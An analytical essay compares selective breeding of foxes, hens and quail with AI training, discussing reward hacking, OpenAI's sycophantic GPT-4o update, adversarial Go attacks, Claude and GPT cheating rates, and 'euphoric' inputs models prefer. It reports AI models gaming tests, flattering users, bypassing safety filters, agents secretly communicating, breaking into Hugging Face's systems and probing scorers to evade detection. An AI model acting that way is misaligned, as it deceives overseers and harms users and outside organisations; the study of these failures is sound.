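Nobody recorded how wolves became dogs, so we can't tell how much of the result came from deliberate selection. We have a much better record of the silver fox experiment that the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in 1959. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* describes how the team started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and bred only from foxes that responded to a human experimenter with friendly behaviour such as whining and tail-wagging. About 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females became parents in each generation. The team periodically brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

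Selection this strict changes a trait far faster than any selection acting on human appetites. If a breeder keeps the top 5 per cent of males and the top 20 per cent of females on a normally distributed score, the parents average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. With the heritability of 0.3 from the earlier sweet-tooth example, the breeder's equation predicts a shift of about 0.5 standard deviations per generation, about 35 times as fast as in that example.

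Selecting the foxes for friendly behaviour seems to have reduced their fear as well. *Being a Dog*, a review of dog domestication, reports that the tame foxes had drastically less cortisol in their blood than unselected foxes and that their adrenal glands reacted less strongly. The experimenters scored only friendly behaviour, so selection could instead have produced foxes that wagged their tails while remaining just as frightened.

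Later critics have mostly attacked a different claim, that selecting for tameness alone also produced floppy ears, curled tails, shorter snouts and other traits common in domestic animals, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* summarises the criticism by Lord and colleagues, who pointed out that the founders came from a fur farm and already showed some of these traits. They also argued that the experiment began with a few unusually friendly foxes, whose chance features could have become common in their descendants. Zeder replied that finding the syndrome in the founders can't show that it doesn't exist. *The taming of the neural crest* adds that most domesticated mammals show only some of the predicted traits.

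The foxes' ancestry matters more to the comparison with training than their ears do. *Fear and Foxes* reports DNA evidence that they had ancestors on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had kept foxes that had beautiful fur and could reproduce in captivity. *Being a Dog* says that people had already bred the Canadian population for docility for more than 50 generations. Belyaev's team therefore started with animals that were already partly tame and moved them further in a chosen direction, rather than turning wild foxes into tame ones within a few decades. The dispute over the syndrome doesn't undermine that result, but it does affect how many unplanned changes we should think accompanied it.

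### Side effects of breeding for production

Farm breeding had less reassuring results, because breeders mostly selected for output and let temperament change as a side effect. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* reports varied results. Pigs bred for rapid lean growth were more fearful and excitable, and more often suffered from porcine stress syndrome. The muscle changes that made them lean also lowered the quality of some of the meat, leaving it pale and soft or dark and dry. Hens bred to lay more eggs and to start laying sooner became more dominant and aggressive than unselected hens.

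Other programmes had the opposite effect. In one study, poultry bred for a higher juvenile weight fought less, and in another, hens that used their feed efficiently were less aggressive. One proposed explanation is that hens save energy by interacting less with other birds and can put that energy into production. So a trait that breeders don't score may improve or deteriorate.

### Muir's hens

Commercial laying hens usually share cages, and they sometimes peck one another to death. Farmers limit this by trimming the birds' beaks and dimming the lights. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) tried to breed the problem out of a line of White Leghorns. He housed each cockerel's daughters in a shared cage, then kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage had done. Between the second generation and the sixth, annual mortality in the shared cages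 fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent.

Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) add in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* that these birds' beaks were untrimmed and that deaths fell to the level of hens living alone. Egg production rose from 91 to 237 per hen housed. That measure counts every hen originally put in the cage, including those that later died, so part of the rise reflects better survival. The selected birds also survived heat better, although Muir had not selected for that.

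Muir's line came from commercial stock, which the company went on breeding conventionally for another 20 years, choosing birds by their productivity in single-hen cages. A later study compared these newer commercial hens with Muir's hens and with an unselected line from the original stock. In single-hen cages, the newer commercial hens laid the most and the unselected hens the least. In cages of twelve, without beak trimming and in full light, Muir's hens laid the most. By 58 weeks of age, 89 per cent of the newer commercial hens in the twelve-hen cages had died, compared with 54 per cent of the unselected hens and 20 per cent of Muir's.

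*The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that more than 20 years of selection increased deaths from aggression and related pecking about tenfold in hens with untrimmed beaks. This is a far bigger rise than from 54 to 89 per cent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The commercial birds in Muir's experiment had been bred in separate cages, where no hen could profit from pecking a neighbour. Selection didn't reward harm directly, but it favoured whatever made a solitary hen productive, and some of those traits evidently made her dangerous to other hens. Output in a single cage was a proxy for productivity on a farm, and the move to shared cages was a distribution shift that exposed the gap between the two. Popular accounts often simplify this design. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*, for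 example, describes Muir breeding one line from the most productive hen in each cage and another from the most productive cages.

Selection can also reward harm directly if breeders score each bird separately in a shared cage. Griffing, whose theory Muir and colleagues used, gave each animal a direct effect *d* on its own performance and a social effect *s* on each of its cage-mates. In a cage of *n* hens, the whole effect of one hen on the cage's output is

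d + (n − 1)s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gene adds ten eggs a year to its carrier's output but reduces each cage-mate's output by two. In a cage of nine, one carrier lowers the cage's yearly total by six eggs (10 − 8 × 2 = −6). Carriers still lay more than the hens around them, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers will spread the gene. Once all nine hens carry it, each lays six fewer eggs a year. A breeder who compares whole cages of relatives will reject families with the gene because they lay less.

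Adding deaths to the score doesn't help if the breeder still scores each bird separately. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* warns that ordinary selection for lower mortality can backfire because it ignores how each hen affects the others, and a hen may survive because she does the pecking.

Experiments on Japanese quail better isolate the effect of scoring because the two selected lines lived under the same conditions. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment that selected quail for weight at six weeks while restricting their food. When researchers counted only a bird's direct effect on its own weight, the quail were no heavier after 23 cycles of selection, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. When they also counted its effects on cage-mates, weight rose by 0.52 grams per hatch. The evidence is modest,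 since the increases in deaths and weight are each only about twice their standard errors.

Muir and colleagues describe a second quail experiment that used the same selection procedure for two lines in cages of sixteen and varied only the cagemates. Birds in one line lived with half-siblings, so a bird with genes for aggression tended to be harmed by relatives with the same genes, which lowered its own weight. Birds in the other line lived with randomly assigned cagemates. Weight increased about ten times as much in the family cages, and the randomly housed line showed no clear gain. Fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6 per cent of the birds in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the others.

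In the hens and quail, what breeders scored determined whether selection favoured harm to cage-mates. Twenty more years of selection made the commercial hens more harmful to each other, while a few generations of selection on a better score made Muir's hens safe to house together. Both programmes were directed and ongoing, and both used the same coarse mechanism. Developers' ability to keep training a network is therefore not reassuring by itself. If raters reward flattering answers and nobody counts the harm to users, more training of that kind resembles the commercial programme.

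### Traits that breeders do not think to score

Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have published a reply to the breeding argument. After their 2025 book came out, a critic pressed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for one, and a staff member answered online. He stressed that the answer was his own and that, as far as he recalled, neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had seen it.

His example was the tiger, whose prey have trouble telling orange from green. Selection by hunting success could therefore leave tigers bright orange, even though that color is conspicuous to humans. He argued that selection controls only the qualities that affect the score, and that others can drift anywhere. Dog breeders got the faces they wanted in pugs and bulldogs, but also breathing problems. Breeders start from a familiar animal that varies in fairly predictable ways, whereas the inner workings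 of a network are much less constrained, so he expects more surprises from training.

The commercial hens fit this argument well, because breeders who kept birds in separate cages could not see how the birds treated each other. But Muir's programme shows that breeders can correct such a fault quickly once they notice it and can measure it. The important question is therefore whether developers can find a network's faults in time.

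One commenter in these discussions doubts that developers can test AIs the way breeders test animals. A breeder can put hens in a shared cage and count the deaths, but a developer can't safely give an AI real power over the world to see what it would do. Giving it a little power at a time may not reveal what it would do with a lot, and a capable AI might recognise a staged test.

Christiano responds to such worries by arguing that developers can use a system nearly as capable as the new one to design difficult tests for it and guide its training. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares tend to respond by assuming a huge gap in intelligence between the overseer and the system in training, which he considers unrealistic. Breeding records can't settle this disagreement because breeders have never had to judge animals as intelligent as they are.

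## What happens when training penalises exploitation

Muir made his hens safe to house together by changing what he scored. Similarly, when developers find that a network exploits a proxy, they can penalise the exploit and continue training. This works only if the network tries the exploit during training, the exploit is detected, and the penalty is larger than the reward the exploit earns. The last condition holds for a snake that eats a cane toad, but probably not for a person who eats ice cream.

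### How a penalty removes an exploit

Reinforcement learning acts on what a network does during training. If a language model never tries to cheat on its programming exercises, a penalty for cheating is never applied, and the model's readiness to cheat stays roughly the same. Penalising a model that does cheat requires a way to detect the cheating, such as a person reading the answers, a program that looks for known tricks, or another model acting as judge. Training reinforces cheating that goes undetected.

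Suppose that a network can do a task in two ways, by honest work or by an exploit. Honest work earns a reward of *r*. The exploit earns *g* more, but the developers' checks catch it with probability *d*, and each time they do, they subtract a penalty *c*. On average the exploit earns

r + g − dc

Suppose honest work earns a reward of *r*, an exploit earns *g* more, and checks catch a fraction *d* of exploits and deduct a penalty *c* for each. The exploit then earns *r* + *g* − *dc* on average, so training discourages it only if *dc* exceeds *g*. With *g* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, the checks have to catch more than 30 per cent of exploits. If they catch only 20 per cent, the exploit still earns 0.1 more than honest work on average, so it spreads despite the penalty.

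A larger penalty makes up for weaker checks. With *c* = 3, the checks need to catch only a little over 10 per cent. But checks also make mistakes. If they penalise honest work with probability *f*, honest work earns *r* − *fc* and the condition becomes

(d − f)c > g

With *f* = 0.1 and the original penalty, the checks must catch more than 40 per cent of exploits. If they flag honest work as often as they flag exploits, no penalty is large enough. Heavy penalties also train the network to avoid honest work that looks suspicious, much as birds that reject odd eggs to avoid raising cuckoos lose some of their own.

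Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a completed task scores 1 and an uncompleted one scores 0. Honest work on an impossible task always scores 0, while a successful exploit scores 1. If developers only cancel the point when they catch an exploit, a caught exploit also scores 0, so attempting one never lowers the network's score. Developers would have to score a caught exploit below an honest failure. If they catch half of all exploits, a caught one has to score below −1 for exploits to score worse on average than honest work.

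The strength of the correction also depends on how often the network tries the exploit. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and let *θ* be a number for its preference, so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

A preference of zero makes the two actions equally likely. The average reward over all runs, if the checks never flag honest work, is *r* + *p*(*g* − *dc*). An RL update moves *θ* in the direction that raises this average, by an amount proportional to the slope:

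change in θ = η · p(1 − p) · (g − dc)

Here *η* is the step size. *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the network tries the exploit half the time, but about 0.001 when it tries the exploit once in 1,000 runs, so the same penalty changes the preference about 250 times less in the second case.

Suppose the checks catch half of all exploits, with *g* = 0.3, *c* = 1 and *η* = 1. Reducing the exploit from one run in two to one in four takes about 24 updates, but reducing it from one run in 1,000 to one in 2,000 takes about 5,000 updates. These figures are averages, and a real update uses a limited batch of runs. When the exploit occurs in one run in 1,000, only about one in eight batches of 256 runs contains an exploit that the checks have caught.

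Very common exploits are also hard to correct. If a network uses an exploit in 999 of 1,000 runs, training has few chances to reward it for doing the task as intended.

The example has a single preference, whereas in a real network many behaviours depend on the same weights. A penalty for one kind of cheating may therefore reduce other kinds that the network has never tried, which would make correction faster than the formula suggests. It may also reduce useful behaviour. Only experiments can show how far a correction spreads.

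### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI blames a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the example's terms, the penalty for flattery used to outweigh the reward, and the update reversed this by raising *g* and diluting the penalty. The ratings may not have been decisive, though, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

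OpenAI's pre-launch checks failed too. They included no test for sycophancy, and the results of its other behaviour tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to showing that the reward was at fault. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

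The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI solved the immediate problem by restoring the old weights, so the episode provides little evidence about how well a penalty would have worked. Natural selection lacks the option of restoring an earlier version, because a population cannot go back to the genes it had before a harmful variant spread unless enough of its members still carry them. OpenAI also promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and it has since added tests for sycophancy to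 its launch process.

Developers can remove a fault within days when a huge number of people have seen and disliked it. Flattery was an easy case because chatbot users can recognise it, but they are less likely to notice when a model reports success on work it never finished.

### Exploits that training seldom produces

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* provides evidence on how much depends on whether a model tries an exploit at all. Golechha, Black and Bloom, working at the UK AI Security Institute, trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models, all openly available, on difficult programming problems. They left loopholes in the tests that let a model pass without solving the problem, and did not penalise models for using them.

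In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most training settings, because they were rewarded for passing whether or not they obeyed.

In another version, the models learned of the loopholes only from documents in an earlier stage of training, not from the prompt. Both Olmo models still learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The GPT-OSS models probably hardly ever tried a loophole, so training had little to reinforce. When the experimenters used the documents and also mentioned the loopholes in the prompt, both GPT-OSS models learned to cheat. A developer who had seen only the runs where the prompt didn't mention the loopholes might have concluded that these models were safe from this kind of exploit, even though those runs had barely tested them.

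The experiment was a reproduction of one by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat during training also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues confirmed the cheating but found the wider misbehaviour much less consistently. In the worst prompted runs, the overall rate of misbehaviour was 4 to 6.4 per cent. In the Olmo models trained on documents, most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one model did 65 per cent of the time. So an unpenalised exploit can have effects beyond the task where it arose, but their size depends heavily on the model and the test.

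A larger experiment suggests why such effects might escape notice. Researchers trained a large commercial model on 80 sets of tasks they knew were exploitable. In simulations, the model then attacked other organisations' computer systems to score well, which it had never done before that training. It appeared well behaved when there was no obvious scorer and misbehaving would earn no reward, so a developer who tested it only in ordinary conversation would have found little to penalise.

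### What happened to the Go programs

The board game Go allows a cleaner test of whether correcting one weakness also removes similar ones, because nobody has to judge whether the program went wrong. Here an opponent exploits the program, whose estimate of which stones are safe is a proxy for their real safety. When the opponent takes advantage of a bad estimate, the program loses the game, so training penalises every exploit that makes it lose.

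In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. The opponent led KataGo to misjudge a ring-shaped group of its own stones, then captured the group. A later version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of the researchers, an expert player, learned to carry out this attack without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs.

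In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program against the attack by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions based on it. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained program in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found that it never lost to the original attacker. When they trained that attacker further against the new version, its win rate rose to 92 per cent with only a slight variation on the old trick. The extra training took 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence.

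They also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91 per cent of games, but it worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead. In February 2024 the developer added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training. Another attacker, using a larger ring, still won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very extensively before each move.

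The developer had devoted only a small part of training to these positions, so Tseng and colleagues trained a defender more thoroughly. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved defender. The defender played 18 per cent of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat the attackers it had met, losing only a few games in a hundred. But a newly trained attacker, which had never played any of the intermediate defenders, won 81 per cent of games against the final one at a moderate level of search. Training this attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender. Replacing the program's neural network with a very different type did not remove the weakness either.

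To a person, most of these attacks look like the same trick, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against it. The programs seem to have learned about particular ring shapes without learning the general idea of a ring. In the two-action example, each new variation corresponds to an exploit with *p* close to zero in training, and the corrections for older variations did not carry over to it.

Training did help somewhat. The original attacker had won 97 per cent of its games against an undefended KataGo, and later attackers needed much more computing power to beat a defender that searched deeply. The attackers also had the great advantage of practising against a frozen opponent, so their success is mainly evidence about exploits that become available after training has ended. A language model has also learned far more concepts than a Go program, so a single correction might cover more variations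 of an exploit.

### Cheating rates in successive language models

Anthropic publishes a safety report, or system card, with each Claude model. The *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 has a section on reward hacking, and later cards report tests for it that use tasks with no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives reward hacking rates for that model and for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

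| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less often in all four conditions. These tests were separate from the training tasks, so whatever reduced the cheating had some effect beyond those tasks. Mythos Preview still cheated on a fifth of the programming problems when explicitly told not to.

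Some of the differences may be chance. All four programming rates are multiples of 2.5 per cent, as they would be with forty runs in each condition. If so, the gap between 45.0 and 37.5 per cent is only three runs. Chance might also explain why Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer tasks when told not to. We also can't credit penalties with the whole improvement, because successive models differ in size, data and much else.

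Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives later figures for something different, the model's behaviour when the company's own staff used it. To complete a user's task, the model occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain improper access to a service. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, about the same rate as for Claude Mythos 5.

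That figure is far below 37.5 per cent, but the two are compatible because most everyday tasks have an honest solution and offer little reason to cheat. If one task in 5,000 offered a reason, and the model cheated on half of those, the overall rate would be 0.01 per cent. An exploit confined to unusual tasks would be just as rare in training if the training tasks resembled everyday ones. Developers can raise *p* by including more impossible tasks, so that the penalty applies more often.

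Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reported that the model had the best score so far on the company's automated test of behaviour and was much less likely than recent models to act outside the limits set for it. The company had also broadened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Because the tests changed, these results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones in the table. The record therefore shows improvement between particular models on particular tests, but no single trend.

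### Cheating by OpenAI's models in 2026

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, found much more cheating in a model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, it tested the model on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other publicly available model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

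METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting every attempt to cheat as a failure gave about 11 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to more than 11,000. METR does not consider any of these estimates reliable.

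The gap between 11 and 270 hours gives a sense of how large *g* can be. On long and difficult tasks, a model that cheats can appear to do far more than it can do honestly, and training that did not detect the cheating would reward the apparent performance. METR's result does not show what OpenAI's training penalised, so we cannot tell from it whether penalties failed or were missing. METR also warns that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

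A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It was running tens of thousands of these agents, which are copies of its models that work through a task on their own, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

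They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given an impossible task by mistake, so honest work would earn them nothing.

The agents seem to have cared more about learning how the scorer worked than about stealing the answers. They already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. In the two-action example, the chance of detection *d* is fixed, and the network can only choose whether to exploit. These agents acted as if they could investigate and change *d*. A penalty gives a sufficiently capable system a reason to do that, because an exploit that would lose reward when *d* is high would gain it when *d*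 is low.

Penalising the visible signs of exploitation can therefore teach a model to conceal it. METR says that OpenAI avoids training on its models' written reasoning for this reason. METR finds it mildly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI's monitoring to find it. It would be more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. For example, if the detected rate of cheating fell from 9 per cent to 3, the model might be cheating a third as often, or it might be cheating as often as before but getting caught a third as often.

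Investigators know less about what causes such behaviour than about how often it occurs. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR had earlier documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into, among other things, whether particular RL training had caused the behaviour. If it had, the penalties in that training were too weak or the checks missed too much, and developers would know which tasks to change.

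### Whether faster correction is enough

One participant in an online debate about the comparison with evolution argues that developers can correct a network much faster than evolution could correct a species. In reinforcement learning, feedback can arrive after a single attempt at a task, whereas evolution takes at least a generation.

In the argument's deliberately stark example, AI systems begin to do something terrible but short of ending the world, such as murdering people. Developers could then add to the training data many situations in which the systems should not murder. An animal breeder would have to wait dozens of generations for mutations that made killing rarer to appear and spread. Those mutations would alter the brain's structure, so they would be more likely to do damage elsewhere. If the breeder was also selecting for intelligence, the mutations that made killing rarer would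 have to compete with those that increased intelligence.

New problems will probably appear as AI systems become more capable, so corrections need to keep pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that correcting a problem takes a month in a network and 30 years in a breeding programme. If a new problem appears every year, and the developers or breeders deal with one at a time, the developers will keep up while the breeders fall further and further behind. The participant argues that training would cope and evolution would not across a wide range of rates at which new problems might appear.

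A critic agreed that developers are better placed than evolution was, but said the advantage is too small to avoid disaster. The critic argued that repeating a crude process faster does not make it more precise. Developers still cannot instil exactly the values they want or tell which values they have instilled, so in the critic's view each correction leaves the problems of proxies and side effects in place. The first participant answered that speed mainly helps developers respond to new problems, and did not claim that this would be decisive by itself.

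The reply is too sweeping. Repetition makes a crude process more precise when its errors are random, because they tend to cancel out. Gradient descent relies on this, since each batch gives only a rough estimate of the best direction. But repetition cannot correct an error in the score. If a thermostat's thermometer reads two degrees too high, checking it every second instead of every hour only brings the room to the wrong temperature sooner. OpenAI began correcting GPT-4o when complaints and early usage revealed a problem that its ratings and tests had missed, and the company's speed then limited the harm.

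Speed can also favour an exploit. When the checks catch too little, every update makes the exploit more common, and a network may go through thousands of updates before anyone examines it. The models in Golechha and colleagues' experiment learned to cheat within a single training run.

The Go experiments show a limit to fast correction that neither side of the debate mentions. The score was exact, because every game had a clear winner, and the cycles of attack and correction took far less time than any breeding programme. Yet after nine rounds, training had still not covered some variations of the same trick. Fast correction gives developers an advantage over evolution when exploits occur often in training and developers can recognise them, but they cannot start correcting an exploit that first appears after deployment until somebody notices it.

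## Superstimuli that appear after training has ended

Once a developer releases a network, its weights normally stay fixed until the next version, and so do any proxies it learned in training. Meanwhile, users, attackers and sometimes the network itself encounter inputs and options that training never covered. The difference in timing between evolution and training then largely disappears.

### Searching for the strongest response

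Gradient descent normally leaves the data alone and changes the weights. Activation maximisation does the reverse. A researcher holds the weights fixed, picks a response to raise, such as the output of one unit inside the network, and computes how a small change in each pixel of an image would affect it. Each pixel value *x* becomes

x + η · ∂a/∂x

where *a* is the response and *η* is again a small step size. The computer repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, often starting from random noise.

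An image optimized to activate a unit can score higher than any natural image, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and adds the results, and every pixel and weight is either +1 or −1. A random image typically scores about 100 above or below zero, because the matches and mismatches nearly cancel out. An image that matches every weight scores 10,000. Photographs aren't random and real networks aren't simple sums, so the gap is usually much smaller, but optimization still raises the score by combining many small effects that rarely line up in natural images.

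Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, call an optimised image a "super stimulus" if it draws a stronger response from a unit than any of the 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. In one example, the best photograph drew a response of 40.55 and the optimised image drew 72.42, about 1.8 times as strong.

XDream works without gradients because it was designed for neurons in living brains, where nobody knows the connections. A network turns lists of numbers into images, the target unit responds to each image, and a genetic algorithm breeds new lists from those that produced the strongest responses. In one example, XDream presented 500 generations of 20 images, and the response levelled off after about 300. It found super stimuli for the vast majority of units tested, across networks of several designs. For a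 unit that detects loudspeakers, the photograph that produced the strongest response showed a loudspeaker, while the optimised image had features reminiscent of loudspeakers but no realistic object.

The same team had already used XDream on macaques and found images that activated neurons in the monkeys' visual cortex more strongly than a large set of natural images did. So evolved visual systems share this weakness with networks trained by gradient descent, and a searcher can find it by trial and error without knowing the inner workings of the brain or the network.

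*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied activation maximisation to TRIBE v2, a model of the human brain that predicts the activity a brain scan would show while someone watches a video. TRIBE v2 takes its input from another network trained on video. Bladon and Bent froze both networks and adjusted only a still picture, over 3,000 steps, to raise the predicted activity of the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. Because some pictures raise predicted activity in many regions at once, Bladon and Bent subtracted the average for the rest of the cortex from the score.

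The resulting pictures contain eye-like patches, ridges like noses and outlines of mouths. The best one had a predicted response of about 0.34 in the face area, roughly four times the 0.08 predicted for a photograph of a face. The same procedure also produced a still picture with streaks that had a strong predicted response in a motion area, although that region typically needs movement to activate it.

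These are a model's predictions, and Bladon and Bent did not test the pictures on people. Their comparison is also much less demanding than XDream's, because it uses only one photograph, and another portrait might have scored well above 0.08.

### Inputs that language models prefer

A strong response in one unit does not necessarily change what a network does. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, comes closer to the case of ice cream, because the team searched for inputs that language models choose over almost everything else. The team was studying what it calls functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything.

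The team measured preferences with forced choices. As Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the method, they gave a model pairs of transcripts, labelled as if it had taken part in both conversations, and asked which had made it happier. They then fitted a mean score *μ* and a spread *σ* to each experience, so that the scores reproduced the choices as well as possible. In a model of this kind, the probability of choosing A over B is

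Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives one half when the two means are equal. If both spreads are 1, a gap of 1 between the means makes A the choice 76 per cent of the time, and a gap of 3 makes it the choice 98 per cent of the time.

The team then searched for inputs with the highest possible scores, which they named euphorics. They adjusted the pixels of 256 × 256 images by gradient descent. Because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, they used RL to train a text generator to write descriptions that the target model would choose. They also made "soft prompts", which are strings of numbers fed into the model in place of words. In every case the signal came only from forced choices.

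The Center for AI Safety's example of a text euphoric for Qwen 2.5 72B, an openly available model, describes sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived comparisons, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life. The optimised images look like coloured static to a person, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman holding a baby.

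*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed walk-through of the study, gives figures for the images. On Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a version that accepts images, the search began from noise with a score of about −2, passed the best natural image after about 75 steps and levelled off near +4.5. When the team ranked optimised images together with 644 text descriptions, the images ranked above at least 97 per cent of the texts, including "cancer is cured". The models' average rating of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their open-ended writing became more positive, although the team had optimised for neither. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming did not fall meaningfully, so the images had not simply disrupted the models' general functioning.

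In the repeated-choice test, a model chose between four options without being told what each contained. The options were pools of euphoric images, good natural images, poor ones, and images optimised to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to try each option in the first four rounds and then chose freely, for up to 100 rounds in total. A model choosing at random would have picked the euphoric option 25 per cent of the time. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B picked it 61 per cent of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 per cent and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 per cent.

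The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20* calls this addiction-like behaviour. But the four options differed only in their images, so any steady preference for one image would also lead the model to choose it repeatedly. Addiction involves continuing despite harm or loss, so a more telling test would make the model give up something for the image, such as finishing a user's task.

In another experiment, the team promised models euphoric images for complying with requests that they would normally refuse. Compliance rose, usually by less than ten percentage points and mostly by less than five. The euphorics are clearly superstimuli in the biologists' sense, but the evidence that they lead to proxy exploitation is weaker. Unlike picking static over a photograph of a garden, which harms nobody, helping with a dangerous request in return for static fails the target that developers trained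 the model for.

The two kinds of euphoric also match the two readings of the ice cream example. The text about sunlight and fresh bread collects things that people are known to like, much as a candy bar concentrates sugar and fat. Nobody could have predicted the particular pattern of static from the model's training data.

### What the preference does not establish

The study does not show that the models enjoy anything. The Center for AI Safety itself states that current systems are not necessarily conscious. Ren acknowledged in Gioino's (2026) *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that models may express wellbeing because developers trained them to sound that way. In the same article, the philosopher Jeff Sebo said it was unclear whether a model was expressing its own feelings or playing the character of a helpful assistant.

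Williams argues that the evidence does not yet establish even functional pleasure, meaning a state that plays the role of pleasure whether or not it is experienced. The choices could reflect a preference, or a judgement that one conversation was better than another, and neither has to be pleasant. In one of the study's tests, models could end a conversation by pressing a "stop button", and they tended to do so in conversations that scored low. But the link was much stronger in some models than in others, and a model that had only learned which topics are inappropriate might act the same way.

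The comparison with evolution requires only a preference that controls behavior. A taste for sugar that controlled what people ate would lead them to ice cream whether or not eating it felt like anything. There is some direct evidence of such control in neural networks. Williams cites an experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity that tracked how much a model preferred a task. Strengthening the pattern could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have turned down, but this did not work in a larger model.

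### Training the response away

The euphorics exploited models with fixed weights, so the results don't show whether further training would remove the response. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) considers models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) to shift their functional welfare. One test it proposes is whether such a model still differs from the original when both receive the same conversation history. But shifting a model's general level of wellbeing is a different aim from making it indifferent to an optimised image, and achieving one would not guarantee the other.

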